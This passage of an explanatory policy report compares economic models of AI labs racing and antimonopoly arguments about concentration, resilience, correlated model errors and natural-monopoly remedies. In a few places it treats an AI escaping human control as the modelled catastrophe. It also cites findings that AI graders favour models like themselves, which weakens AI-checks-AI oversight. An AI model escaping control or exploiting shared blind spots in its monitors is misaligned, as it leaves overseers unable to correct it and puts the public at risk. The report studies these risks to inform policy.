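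Every surviving lab is worth B, and the winner also gets a prize Π, which Gan sets at 3B. A lab with a one-in-three chance of the prize therefore has an expected payoff of B + 3B/3 = 2B. The worse odds lower this payoff by about 0.05B, or 2.5 per cent. Including the loss from waiting, the delay lowers it by 2.75 per cent.

In return, the lab makes a catastrophe less likely. But each of the three labs produces a third of the industry's hazard, so one lab's delay removes only a third of what a delay by all three would. The lab will accept the month only if a delay by everyone would cut the hazard by at least 3 × 2.75 = 8.25 per cent. For N labs the hurdle is:

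Nr + κ(N − 1)Π / (Π + NB)

The first term is the cost of waiting, multiplied by N because each lab counts only one Nth of the hazard it removes. The second term is the gain from taking the prize from N − 1 competitors, which depends on the size of the prize relative to the total value of the industry, Π + NB. Both terms grow as labs are added.

| Labs | Cost of waiting (% a month) | Contest for the prize (% a month) | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
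|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan assumed the 75 per cent in the middle row. He took it, the three labs and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to produce that figure. The model calculates how far the risk moves from 75 per cent when its inputs change.

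Under a common rule, no lab gains or loses ground, and the labs count all the hazard they create. The hurdle is then just r, or 0.25 per cent a month. The labs would extend the takeoff period to 69 months, and the catastrophe probability would fall to 6 per cent. That delay of more than four years may be unrealistic. If the rule could add only 12 months, the probability would be 47 per cent.

Setting N to 1 in the formula also leaves only r, so a single lab would choose the same pace as labs under a common rule. Most of the benefit of mergers therefore comes from the last one, which creates a monopoly. In the main version of the model, going from five labs to four changes nothing, because labs race at the maximum pace in either case. Going from four to three lowers the probability of catastrophe by 6 percentage points, three to two by 22, and two to one by about 47.

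### Restraint, a smaller prize, publication and the White House accord

Gan then tries other ways to slow three racing labs. If one lab alone adopts the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a drop 27 per cent as large as the rule would bring if it bound all three.

UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result in the Bueno de Mesquita model, where competitors should slow down if one firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, whether they slow down depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs. When one lab slows slightly, its competitors have better odds of winning and more to lose in a catastrophe, but each extra month of speed also improves their odds by more than before. They slow down only if Π/B is more than N(N − 2), which is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and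 8 for four. With a prize of 3B, competitors would therefore slow down in a two-lab race, keep the same pace in a three-lab race, and speed up in a four-lab race. Having fewer developers could make voluntary restraint more useful, even if it didn't make anyone more careful to begin with.

Shrinking the winner's prize reduces the risk more than one lab's restraint does. If the prize fell from 3B to B, the hurdle for three labs would drop from 8.3 to 4.5 per cent a month, and the catastrophe probability would drop to 49 per cent. That is slightly better than merging three labs into two without changing the prize.

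If speed had no effect on who won, three separate labs would lower the probability to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Gan warns that this share depends on the order of the calculation. If each lab first has to count all the hazard it creates, then removing the effect of speed on who wins closes only 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent.

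In the model, full publication would slow the labs as much as the common rule. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so research would no longer improve any lab's odds of winning. Each lab would also have to weigh the danger from every lab, because its findings would advance the others too. But a delay in publishing gives the publisher a head start, and private research lets labs compete for a lead again. The model also leaves out foreign competitors that could use the findings. The only catastrophe it covers is an AI that escapes control, so it omits the risk that someone misuses published work to build a weapon.

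Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in the model every lab has as much reason to hurry as before.

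The audits could still push labs to do more safety work. Gan tests this by raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent. The catastrophe probability falls from 75 to 54 per cent, even though the labs use some of the gain to go faster and put the rest of their resources into capability research. An agreement that doesn't change the number of labs therefore lowers the probability by 21 points, about as much as merging three labs into two does in the model. Gan argues that the same safety share under a common rule would bring the probability down to 4 per cent.

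### Which assumptions drive the results?

The main version of Gan's model assumes that three labs moving at a given pace are exactly as dangerous as two, so each lab's share of the danger shrinks as more labs enter. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of incentives, but it also assumes part of the result, because a lab with a smaller share of the danger has less reason to care about it.

Gan also tries a version in which each lab carries a fixed amount of hazard, so each new lab adds another source of danger. The hurdle is then 7.5 per cent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five, so each lab would be slightly more careful with four labs than with three. Total danger still rises with every lab from one to five because more labs could cause a catastrophe, but that rise depends on the numbers Gan chose and is not a general rule.

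Polborn (2025), who also co-wrote the NBER paper, had already found a similar pattern in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that model, each player decides how tightly to restrict a risky technology, and the least restricted version determines the risk for everyone. Risk is lowest with a single developer and highest with two. Adding competitors beyond two makes everyone less reckless, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are many contestants.

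Polborn's result holds when players value winning much less than avoiding a catastrophe. In Gan's symbols, the incentive to take more risk is proportional to (N − 1)Π / (N(Π + NB)), where B is what a player loses in a catastrophe. With Π at half of B, this is 0.100 for two players, 0.095 for three and 0.083 for four. With Π = 3B, it is 0.30, 0.33 and 0.32, so the incentive is stronger with three players than with two. The expression is the contest term of Gan's hurdle, divided by N because a player in Polborn's model that moves first to a riskier level counts all the danger it adds, while each of Gan's labs counts only an Nth. An extra competitor therefore adds less to the incentive in Polborn's model. Whether a fourth developer makes the other three more reckless depends largely on how much of the added danger each believes it is responsible for.

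Delay reduces danger in Gan's model only because labs learn about safety in the meantime. At the racing pace, a month's delay cuts danger by 10.8 per cent through extra safety knowledge and raises it by 2.6 per cent through longer exposure to a dangerous model. If labs learned nothing, slowing down would increase danger at every speed, and even a common rule would not slow them. Someone who thinks safety research needs the most advanced models to progress would expect much less benefit from delay than Gan does.

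The gain also depends on the starting risk. If the catastrophe probability at full speed were 25 per cent, a common rule would lower it to about 4 per cent, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Below about 12 per cent, no value of κ fits the assumed race, because the losses from waiting would by themselves make the labs go faster than Gan assumes. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Those researchers were not asked about a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous, but many would probably still reject the numbers used in the model.

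The labs in Gan's model are also identical, and each picks one research share and keeps to it. Real developers differ in ability and caution, and they can respond to one another over time, as the two firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model of mutual restraint. Polborn allows players to value winning differently and finds that the one who values it most sets the level of restraint for all. A merger of two cautious developers would reduce the number of competitors but leave that player in place.

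None of the three main models includes a regulator or court that penalizes reckless developers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. If so, a government could weaken the incentive to race without changing the number of developers.

Competition can also make developers more cautious when they learn from one another's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a product now or test it first. A firm that releases early wins more customers, but it also reveals whether the technology is safe, and a competitor with similar technology learns this without taking the risk itself. Competition can lead both firms to release too early, or it can lead each to wait for the other, so that fewer firms release early than would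 be best for the two together. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm, which fits a faulty medical chatbot much better than an AI that has escaped control.

They also find that a monopolist does not automatically release at the right time. A single firm weighs its profit against the share of the harm it would have to pay for, but the right time also depends on the benefit to customers and the harm to everyone else. If customers gain twice what the firm earns, but outsiders would suffer nine times what it would pay in damages, the firm will release too early even without a competitor.

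Gan's model of a single lab has the same gap, because the lab's payoff leaves out both customers and harm to outsiders. None of the three race models includes high prices, political power, or the danger of everyone depending on one company's system. They compare risks during the race, and a monopoly has no other drawbacks in them.

### Would a merged developer go faster?

A merger also combines talent and computing power. Three labs that train similar models repeat many of the same experiments, and a merged lab could run different ones instead. Investors might put more money into a company with no competitors and higher profits. Bell Labs, which belonged to a telephone monopoly, produced many of the inventions behind modern computing. A merged developer that moved faster than the separate labs had might reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

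In the Armstrong model, the effect of a merger depends on which teams merge. If three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and enmity is 1, the leader is ahead by 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. If the top two merge and stay at 1.0, the lead grows to 0.4 and the chance falls to 60 per cent. If pooling their talent raises their capability to 1.2, the chance falls to 40 per cent, because a stronger leader can take more precautions. But if the second and third teams merge and reach 0.95, the lead halves and the chance rises to 95 per cent. A merger among companies behind the leader could therefore make the race more dangerous.

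Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues already allow for pooling, because their model keeps the industry's total resources fixed regardless of the number of firms. A merged firm may well be faster than either of the firms that formed it, but the industry as a whole slows down and spends more on safety. This answers the objection only if the total is fixed in reality. If a merger attracted new investment or ended a lot of duplicated work, the industry's effective resources could grow. The extra resources would still reduce the risk of doom if there were fewer firms than the critical number, although AGI would arrive sooner.

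Gan makes the opposite assumption. Each of his labs has its own computers, so when three labs become two, a third of the industry's computing power disappears, whereas a real merger would keep it. In the model, quadrupling a lab's research computing power doubles its pace, so doubling that power makes the lab about 1.4 times as fast. If a merged lab had twice the computers and still used half of them for capability research, it would finish the takeoff period in about 14 months instead of 18. If it cut that share to the 11 per cent that Gan finds for a two-lab race, it would take about 23 months.

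Gan's merged lab would cut its research share further and arrive after 27.7 months, as if it had gained no computers, because its payoff depends on when it arrives and how dangerous the journey is, not on how many computers it uses. But the model leaves out what customers pay for the computing power that isn't used for research. A real company has to weigh research against paying customers, and with twice as many computers it might well use some of them to go faster. The merged lab would also have twice as many safety researchers. Gan leaves this out too, because safety learning in his model depends on the share of computing power, not the amount. Pooling could therefore make a merged developer faster, safer or both, and we can't tell which from these models.

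### How far to trust the conclusions

The 2026 papers by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Choi and colleagues, and Gan are working papers, so their results may change. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and checked the output himself. None of the three papers estimates its catastrophe probabilities from data about real AI developers. The figures of 53, 75 and 81 per cent are useful for comparing policies within one model, but they are not forecasts.

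The best-supported conclusion is that a close contest for a large prize makes developers less careful than they would be if they acted together. Armstrong and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Polborn, and Gan all reach it from different assumptions, and Choi and colleagues reach it for part of the range they study. This conclusion supports reducing the number of developers, but it also supports widening a careful leader's advantage, making the prize smaller, or binding all developers to the same pace.

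The models give weaker support to the claim that each additional developer raises the danger. The claim fails in Armstrong and colleagues' model when skill matters most and each team knows only its own strength. It also fails in Polborn's model when there are more than two players and they fear a catastrophe much more than they value winning. In Gan's model, total risk rises with each added lab until all of them race at the maximum. But if each lab carries a fixed hazard, the labs become slightly more careful as more are added after the third.

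The models therefore give little reason to expect that a merger from nine developers to eight, or from five to four, would reduce risk much. They most strongly support consolidating into a single developer, which almost nobody in the safety camp defends in print. Gan's common rule would reduce risk by the same amount with three developers still in business, provided all three followed it.

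## Why do antimonopoly scholars think concentration makes AI less safe?

Antimonopoly scholars start with what happens when hospitals, banks and armies all depend on the same few AI companies, which the race models leave out. They also worry about more kinds of failure than safety researchers usually do, including systems that misdiagnose patients, leak private data or stop working. They disagree about how much AI people should want, so it helps to consider their accounts of the problem separately.

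### How the critics describe the harm

Narechania and Sitaraman sort the harms of an unregulated AI oligopoly into four groups. The first is economic abuse. A dominant company can overcharge customers, copy their products, favour its own, buy potential competitors or make it hard for customers to leave. This is partly a prediction, since they see no clear sign that ASML, which has no competitor in advanced chip-printing machines, has exploited its position. But the chipmaker TSMC has already put Apple ahead of other customers during a chip shortage.

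The second group covers threats to national security and resilience, such as the failure of a supplier that everyone relies on. The third is inequality, because a few companies, along with their executives and shareholders, would take most of the income from AI, widening the gaps within and between countries. The fourth is damage to democracy, since the owners of a few models could influence what millions of people read. Narechania and Sitaraman don't rank these harms or claim that the list is complete.

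They also trace some bias and privacy problems to market structure. A large AI company might sell facial recognition software that often misidentifies people from one ethnic group. If the company also controls the photographs and computing power that a competitor would need, the police have nothing better to buy and the company has little reason to fix the fault. A company with the only good data for diagnosing a certain cancer could likewise stop paying to improve accuracy. With real competitors, either company might lose customers to a fairer or more accurate product. Narechania and Sitaraman don't promise that this would happen, and they want competition to complement direct rules on bias and privacy. Their caution is sensible, because competitors that train on similar photographs may all have the same bias.

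The Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly think tank in Washington and Brussels, expects AI to repeat the harms of search engines, social media and online shopping. Its *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) lists misinformation, the decline of journalism, unpaid creative work, surveillance advertising, the abuse of workers and small businesses, and finally the threat to resilience and security. The institute wants regulators to focus on threats to individual liberty and democratic institutions.

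In *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, a report the Open Markets Institute released with Mozilla, von Thun and Hanley (2024) explain how the large technology companies could extend their power into AI. They name five advantages these companies have over newcomers: computing power, data, capital, technical expertise, and an ecosystem of products that people already use. Each advantage can strengthen the others. For example, a popular AI service collects more data on how people use it, which its developer uses to improve the service and attract more users. The companies can also afford to lose money for years. Meta's virtual-reality division had lost more than $40 billion, which would have bankrupted almost any start-up.

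Von Thun and Hanley thought this would make established companies exceptionally hard to challenge. That has not happened so far in the model layer, where nine developers had fairly close scores on Epoch AI's index in July 2026. In their summary, they link safety to consumer choice, writing that less competition would leave consumers with less choice, including "fewer options that put their privacy and safety first".

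The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, is more hostile to the technology itself. In *2023 Landscape*, Kak and Myers West (2023) argue that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech. The institute's 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, adds that companies and governments mostly use AI on people, who can't see how it judges them or challenge the result. It gives examples from banking, hiring, criminal justice and immigration enforcement.

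More suppliers wouldn't help, for example, a job applicant whom a hiring program rejects, because she didn't choose the program and can't switch to another. The employer is the customer, and it may be satisfied with the program. AI Now therefore rejects the industry's pursuit of ever larger models, while Narechania and Sitaraman want more companies to be able to build on them.

### When a supplier fails

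The simplest safety argument against concentration is that a single supplier's failure spreads to everyone who depends on it. Narechania and Sitaraman imagine a cloud provider that suffers a cyberattack, a storm at one of its data centres, or an employee's mistake. Dozens of AI applications, and the businesses that rely on them, could shut down for hours or days. Customers couldn't easily restart their systems with another provider, because the clouds are not compatible. It would also be hard to predict how far the failure would spread, because outsiders can't see all the ways cloud companies and their customers depend on one another. The US Treasury similarly warned in 2023 that an incident at one of the few large cloud providers could affect many financial firms at once.

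A failure in the chip layer would spread more slowly. If a war over Taiwan stopped production at TSMC, the supply of new advanced chips would collapse, but the chips already in data centres would keep working. A researcher who wants AI development to slow down might see some benefit in the shortage.

Suppose each supplier of an essential service has a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year. The table compares one supplier that serves everyone with five that each serve a fifth of the customers. In the last column, the five share a weak point, such as a cloud provider, so they always fail together.

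| | One supplier | Five independent suppliers | Five suppliers with one shared weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one fails | 2% | 9.6% | 2% |
| Chance that all fail together | 2% | about 3 in a billion | 2% |
| Average share of customers affected | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Independent suppliers make a partial failure more likely and a total failure almost impossible, though they don't reduce the average number of customers who lose service. This trade-off is good for a country's hospitals, because if a fifth of them lose their computer systems, the rest can take patients. It is even better if customers can switch to a supplier that is still running.

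But suppliers can look independent when they aren't. Five model developers that rent from the same cloud belong in the last column, even though an index of concentration in the model layer would show healthy competition. On this argument, splitting up the model layer would do little for resilience unless the developers also used different clouds.

### One flaw in many products

In the same way, a fault inside a model can spread to every application built on it. Narechania and Sitaraman imagine doctors relying on a single model for certain diagnoses, and the model giving plausible but wrong answers because of faulty training. Regulators or competitors might normally catch the mistakes. But in a pandemic, if only one company could supply the system quickly, many patients could get the wrong treatment before anyone noticed. They have a similar worry about an army that uses one model both to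 design its equipment and to respond automatically to attacks.

More suppliers help only if their models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do by comparing the answers of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

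Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors. That supports the antimonopoly argument, since a model from a second company should be a better safeguard than another model from the same company. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. So the models businesses most want to use may be the least independent of one another.

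Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They also found that a language model grading other models' answers favours the models most like itself. This matters to safety researchers as well, because companies increasingly use AI to check AI, and a checker with the same blind spots as the system it checks will miss the errors those blind spots cause.

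Both studies rely mainly on test questions. Some of the shared "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key, which would count against every good model. Neither study shows whether two models would fail in the same emergency or under the same attack, and the models tested are now old. Still, the results make it hard to assume that models from five developers provide five independent opinions.

Partial independence can still be useful. Let p be the share of questions that each of two models gets wrong, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always err together. The share that both get wrong is:

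p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each model's error rate, p, is 10 per cent and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 per cent of questions. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5 per cent. If they give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases, as on the leaderboard, comparing their answers would miss errors on 3.3 per cent of questions. A hospital that compared them would still catch about two-thirds of the first model's mistakes. The value of 0.5 is invented, but the example shows that a second supplier can be worth having even when it is far from independent.

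Competition policy can't easily make AI developers independent of each other, because they train models on much of the same public text, use similar training methods, and many use the same tools. Narechania and Sitaraman note that PyTorch, a software framework released by Meta, is the most popular framework among academic researchers, so a serious fault in it could affect models from otherwise unconnected developers. Applications built on the same open-weight model may also share a flaw, even if they have different owners. Anyone can examine the model and try to repair it, but each application's owner then has to install the repair.

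Narechania and Sitaraman also doubt that open models will free customers from the largest companies. Some licences restrict use. The licence for Llama 3.1, for example, required Meta's approval for applications with more than 700 million users. Open models still need chips and clouds, and a large company can use open software to strengthen its own position, as Google did with Android. These doubts apply more to resilience than to price, because a free model puts pressure on prices even if everyone runs it in the same three clouds.

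### Customers who cannot leave

A supplier has less reason to maintain quality if its customers can't leave. Narechania and Sitaraman describe how cloud computing customers get locked in. A start-up rents computing power because it can't afford a data centre. Once it has grown, its own system might be cheaper, but moving is so expensive and difficult that it often stays. They cite an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the top 50 public software companies could add about $100 billion to their combined market value by leaving the cloud. If customers stay despite the expense, they may also stay despite poor security or unreliable service.

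Suppliers can use the same dependence to sell AI. The AI Now Institute describes cloud companies that automatically add AI features to business software and then raise the price. The Brookings article *From open internet to open intelligence* describes a longer-running pattern in online platforms, which promoted openness while they were growing and became more closed once they dominated. Switching became harder, and the public bore more of the harm from lost privacy, misinformation and dangers to children.

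Switching models seems easier than switching cloud providers. The leading model changes every few weeks, and some ChatGPT users moved to Claude during the boycott in early 2026. A business that uses a model through an API can often try another developer's model with modest changes to its software. The lock-in argument therefore applies more to the companies that supply computing power than to the frontier developers that safety researchers worry about.

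Customers' freedom to leave also improves only what they can notice and care about. A law firm will notice if a model invents court cases, but it can't tell whether the developer tested the model's ability to help make a biological weapon. It also has little commercial reason to ask, because almost all of the harm would fall on other people. So competition could make AI products more reliable without reducing the risk of a catastrophe, and could even raise that risk by pushing developers to rush the tests that customers never see.

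### Owning several layers

A company that owns several layers of the AI stack often sells to its own competitors. Narechania and Sitaraman expect such companies to give their own applications lower prices or earlier access to better models. They cite reports that Nvidia considers who the final customer is when it allocates scarce chips, and prefers not to send large numbers to companies trying to compete with it. Several software companies have complained that Amazon copied products that ran in its cloud and sold its own versions. Investors may avoid a business if they expect its cloud provider to copy it, and economists call such areas of the market "kill zones".

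These conflicts of interest are mainly commercial, but they can affect safety. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that governments worried about malicious users could make cloud or model providers liable for what their customers do, so that providers would have to screen them, though they admit this could make it harder for new companies to enter. Under such a rule, a cloud provider that owned part of an AI developer would be policing its own investment. Given the size of Amazon's stake in Anthropic, cutting Anthropic off over a safety problem would be far more expensive for Amazon than losing an ordinary customer.

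Owning several layers can also have advantages. Chips that a company designs for its own models may run them more efficiently, and engineers who control the whole system might find a fault sooner. Narechania and Sitaraman compare such claims to those in an old dispute over whether American cable companies should have to open their broadband networks to other internet providers. The cable companies said that good service required control of the network, but they also profited from that control, so outsiders found it hard to tell the technical reason from the commercial one. Narechania and Sitaraman leave open whether chips and clouds work better together, and want a regulator with technical expertise to find out.

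### Racing and loss of control

Narechania and Sitaraman's four groups of harm don't include loss of control, and their case for competition doesn't address whether having more model developers would lead companies to cut testing short. They treat faster innovation as a benefit. Sitaraman does the same in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. At about the same time, US Vice President J.D. Vance criticised "excessive regulation" of AI at a summit in Paris. Sitaraman feared policymakers would conclude that they shouldn't slow down the biggest American companies. He argued that protecting national champions would weaken the competition that drives innovation in the long run.

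This is less of an argument for speeding up an AI race than people who fear one might think, because much of the innovation that Sitaraman wants is in applications. A better tool for reading X-rays doesn't make a frontier model more dangerous, but it does bring in money for the model's supplier, and some of that money will pay for the next model.

The Open Markets Institute has said a little more about extreme risks, mostly to dismiss them. Von Thun (2023), in *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate*, warns that AI companies could distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks such as planetary extinction". In the next sentence he lists "algorithms gone rogue" among the failures that could disrupt industries and public services dependent on a few suppliers. He doesn't explain how an algorithm would go rogue, but clearly treats it as a problem of dependence, much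 like a server outage. The institute's more recent *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* lists surveillance, manipulation, damage to journalism, job losses and the capture of public infrastructure, but not loss of control. In its advice to the US government, the Open Markets Institute (2025) presented more competition in the industry as a way to lead the world in AI.

The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) argues that technology companies and national security officials use competition with China to resist regulation of Big Tech. It argues that this has affected antitrust policy, data privacy and government support for large AI projects. The institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* (2025) describes AI companies that have come to seem too strategically important to fail. *AI's False Gods* (2025), also from the institute, extends the criticism to the race to build AGI and refers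 to "so-called" existential risks.

This criticism combines two separate claims. One is that America must not regulate its AI companies because China would overtake it. AI Now gives good reasons to distrust this claim, especially when it comes from companies that would escape regulation. The other is that companies take less care when competitors are close behind. Safety researchers rely on this claim, and usually conclude that governments should regulate more. Both concerns can apply to the same company, which can exploit talk of a race when lobbying in Washington while actually racing its competitors.

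The companies' motives also don't settle whether AI could escape human control. Extinction may be possible even if executives gain from warning about it. And such warnings can be sincere, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest with their race model.

This reflects a disagreement about what AI can do. AI Now wrote in 2025 that AI systems often fail at basic tasks in real conditions, citing a 2022 paper. Safety researchers fear systems that work very well. Models have improved a great deal since 2022, so AI Now's claim is now a much weaker reason to dismiss loss of control. It is still a fair warning about agencies that buy systems they haven't tested.

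AI Now may nevertheless be closer to the safety camp than the other antimonopoly authors. It opposes the drive to build larger models at any cost, and ending that drive would slow every frontier developer. Its reasons differ from the safety camp's and include workers' rights, energy use and democratic control.

### Failures that no backup can fix

Safety researchers can accept almost everything antimonopoly scholars say about outages, flaws and lock-in, and still prefer fewer developers. Suppose that the 2 per cent in the earlier table is each developer's yearly chance of causing a global catastrophe, such as the spread of an engineered virus, instead of an outage. The catastrophe would also harm the other four developers' customers, so dividing the market into fifths would no longer limit the damage, and having a spare supplier would not help. The important number is then the chance that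 at least one developer causes a catastrophe, which is 9.6 per cent with five independent developers and 2 per cent with one.

Antimonopoly scholars have a partial answer, because the damage from some catastrophes would depend on how widely people used the system. A model that ran most government offices, hospitals and power grids could do more harm if it escaped control than one with a fifth of the market. Other developers' models might help people detect the problem or repair the damage, if they didn't share the first model's weakness. But market share hardly matters if a single copy of a model could cause a catastrophe, as it might if someone used it to design a weapon.

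Correlated errors weaken the arguments for both consolidation and deconcentration. If five developers always made the same mistakes, they would avoid the unilateralist's curse and be no more dangerous than one, but they would be no more resilient either. Research on language models suggests that their errors are partly correlated, so an additional developer probably adds less protection than antimonopoly scholars hope for and less danger than a calculation that treats developers as independent implies.

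The comparison also assumes that one developer would be as careful as each of the five. A monopolist whose customers can't leave might be less careful, and five close competitors might rush. If each of five independent developers had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 4.9 per cent, so a monopolist would be the worse choice only if it were about five times as dangerous as each of them. Antimonopoly scholars give plausible reasons why a monopolist would neglect reliability, bias and privacy, but no evidence that it would be five times as likely to lose control of its AI.

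## How would breakups, structural separation and public-utility rules work on AI companies?

If AI is too concentrated, the choice of remedy depends partly on costs. If several companies can supply frontier AI almost as cheaply as one, a government can break up a dominant company and rely on competition afterward. In a natural monopoly, where one company can supply the whole market at lower cost than several could, the pieces of a broken-up company would tend to fail or merge until one was left. Governments have usually let natural monopolies, such as local electricity networks, keep their markets but regulated their prices and service.

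### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

In symbols, the condition for a natural monopoly is:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, so the left side is one company's cost and the right side is the total cost for two companies that split the production. High fixed costs tend to make the condition true because both companies would have to pay them.

Narechania (2022), in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, argued that some machine-learning applications are natural monopolies. The most likely candidates are those that cost a great deal to develop and optimise, and that improve as more people use them and supply data. He thinks public regulation usually works better than competition for these applications, as it did for railways, electric grids and telephone networks.

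The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib disagree that AI is a natural monopoly, at least for general-purpose models. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) compares the cost of training with the size of the market. By their rough figures, OpenAI may have spent $1 billion training GPT-5 and about $5 billion a year answering users' questions. OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025.

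On those figures, one company would spend $6 billion to serve everyone, and two companies that split the customers would spend $7 billion, or 17 per cent more. For a railway that costs $5 billion to build and $1 billion to run, a second line would raise the total by 83 per cent, from $6 billion to $11 billion. One company is still cheaper in the AI example, so the condition for a natural monopoly strictly holds. Goldstein and Salib's argument is better read as a claim that the waste is small and that competition is worth that waste.

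Goldstein and Salib also argue that followers can catch up cheaply. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, but in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model for just over $5 million. That figure excludes the research behind the training run, as they acknowledge, though others can now repeat the run without paying for that research. They also cite an estimate from Epoch AI researchers that training costs halve every eight months. They write that railways would not have been much of a natural monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast.

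Their third argument is that a popular chatbot doesn't improve automatically as more people join, the way a social network does. Since late 2024, labs have improved their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. This takes well-designed problems and virtual environments, and user data matters much less. Customers also want different things. Someone may pay for both Claude and ChatGPT because one writes better code and the other is better at mathematics.

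Events since 2022 mostly support Goldstein and Salib. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which in 2017 looked like the obvious future monopolist. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for its o3 model and $1.25 for GPT-5, the more capable model that followed.

But Goldstein and Salib also cite a 2024 Epoch AI analysis that found computing costs for the largest training runs doubling every eight months. If both trends held for two years, the cost of matching a $100 million model would fall to $12.5 million, while a new frontier model would cost $800 million. Customers could then have many suppliers of good models even if only one or two companies could afford to build the most advanced ones. Labs must also keep spending heavily on research between training runs to stay at the frontier, so research is a fixed cost too.

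Part of the dispute is about definitions. McNish (2026) complains that natural monopoly has become a "unicorn", something people can describe in theory but never find in practice. McNish proposes a five-part test for when to regulate a product as a natural monopoly, and uses the theory to determine when antitrust, separation, equal treatment or interoperability is the right tool for large technology companies.

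The two sides are closer on policy than on theory. Goldstein and Salib mainly oppose the kind of utility regulation in which a government accepts one dominant company and controls its price and quality. They think this would be a disaster even if AI were a natural monopoly, because nobody knows which research will succeed and many companies need to make expensive bets. They advise doing "nothing, at least for now". But Narechania and Sitaraman want to use most of the tools they propose to keep markets open, and Goldstein and Salib accept that measures designed to increase competition fit their own analysis. Goldstein and Salib's essay also leaves out chips and cloud computing, which they agree look more concentrated, so someone could accept their whole argument and still want to separate Amazon's cloud business from its AI models.

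A competitive market can also contain very powerful companies. Goldstein and Salib imagine four AI companies in 2045, each with revenue of $10 trillion and a profit margin of about 1 per cent. None could overcharge its customers, but the thin margins would do little to reassure an antimonopoly scholar who worries about political influence.

### Can open models do the job instead?

If anyone can download a good model, a government may not need to intervene against the companies that sell models. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt this, partly because open models still depend on chips and cloud computing. Developers also release some models much more openly than others, so a competitor can't tell much from the word "open" about what it may do with a model.

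A cloud company can use its position against an open product. In 2019, Amazon released a database service based on MongoDB, an open-source database that others had developed. A cloud company could do the same with an open model, or build its own model into software its customers already use. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that Linux never seriously challenged Windows on personal computers, and that the Firefox browser lost out to larger companies that adopted its features.

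Linux is a mixed example, because most home users never adopted it but it runs most of the world's servers. Open models could likewise succeed as components in other companies' products. The best open models have stayed within a few months of the best closed ones, although Narechania and Sitaraman also expected open models to fall behind quickly. Goldstein and Salib's argument depends on followers staying close enough that no leader can charge monopoly prices for long, and so far the followers have.

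Open models could increase demand for computing power, since each new company that runs one needs chips. For a safety researcher, releasing them is an awkward form of deconcentration, because it spreads the models but leaves the suppliers of computing power, who could cut off a dangerous user, as concentrated as before.

### Why not rely on antitrust suits?

Antitrust law already forbids many abuses of monopoly power. Narechania and Sitaraman want enforcers to keep using it, but they prefer rules that apply in advance, because American courts have made several kinds of antitrust cases hard to win.

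Predatory pricing means selling below cost to drive out a competitor and raising prices later. The plaintiff has to show that the company was likely to recover its losses. An AI company might lose money on every customer for years, and a court would have to guess whether it could ever earn the money back.

In a price squeeze, a company charges its competitors a high price for something they need and sells its own finished product cheaply. Internet providers accused AT&T of doing this with broadband lines. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that AT&T had no duty to sell them wholesale lines, so it didn't have to leave them room for a profit. A cloud company could make a similar defence if an AI developer complained about the price of chips.

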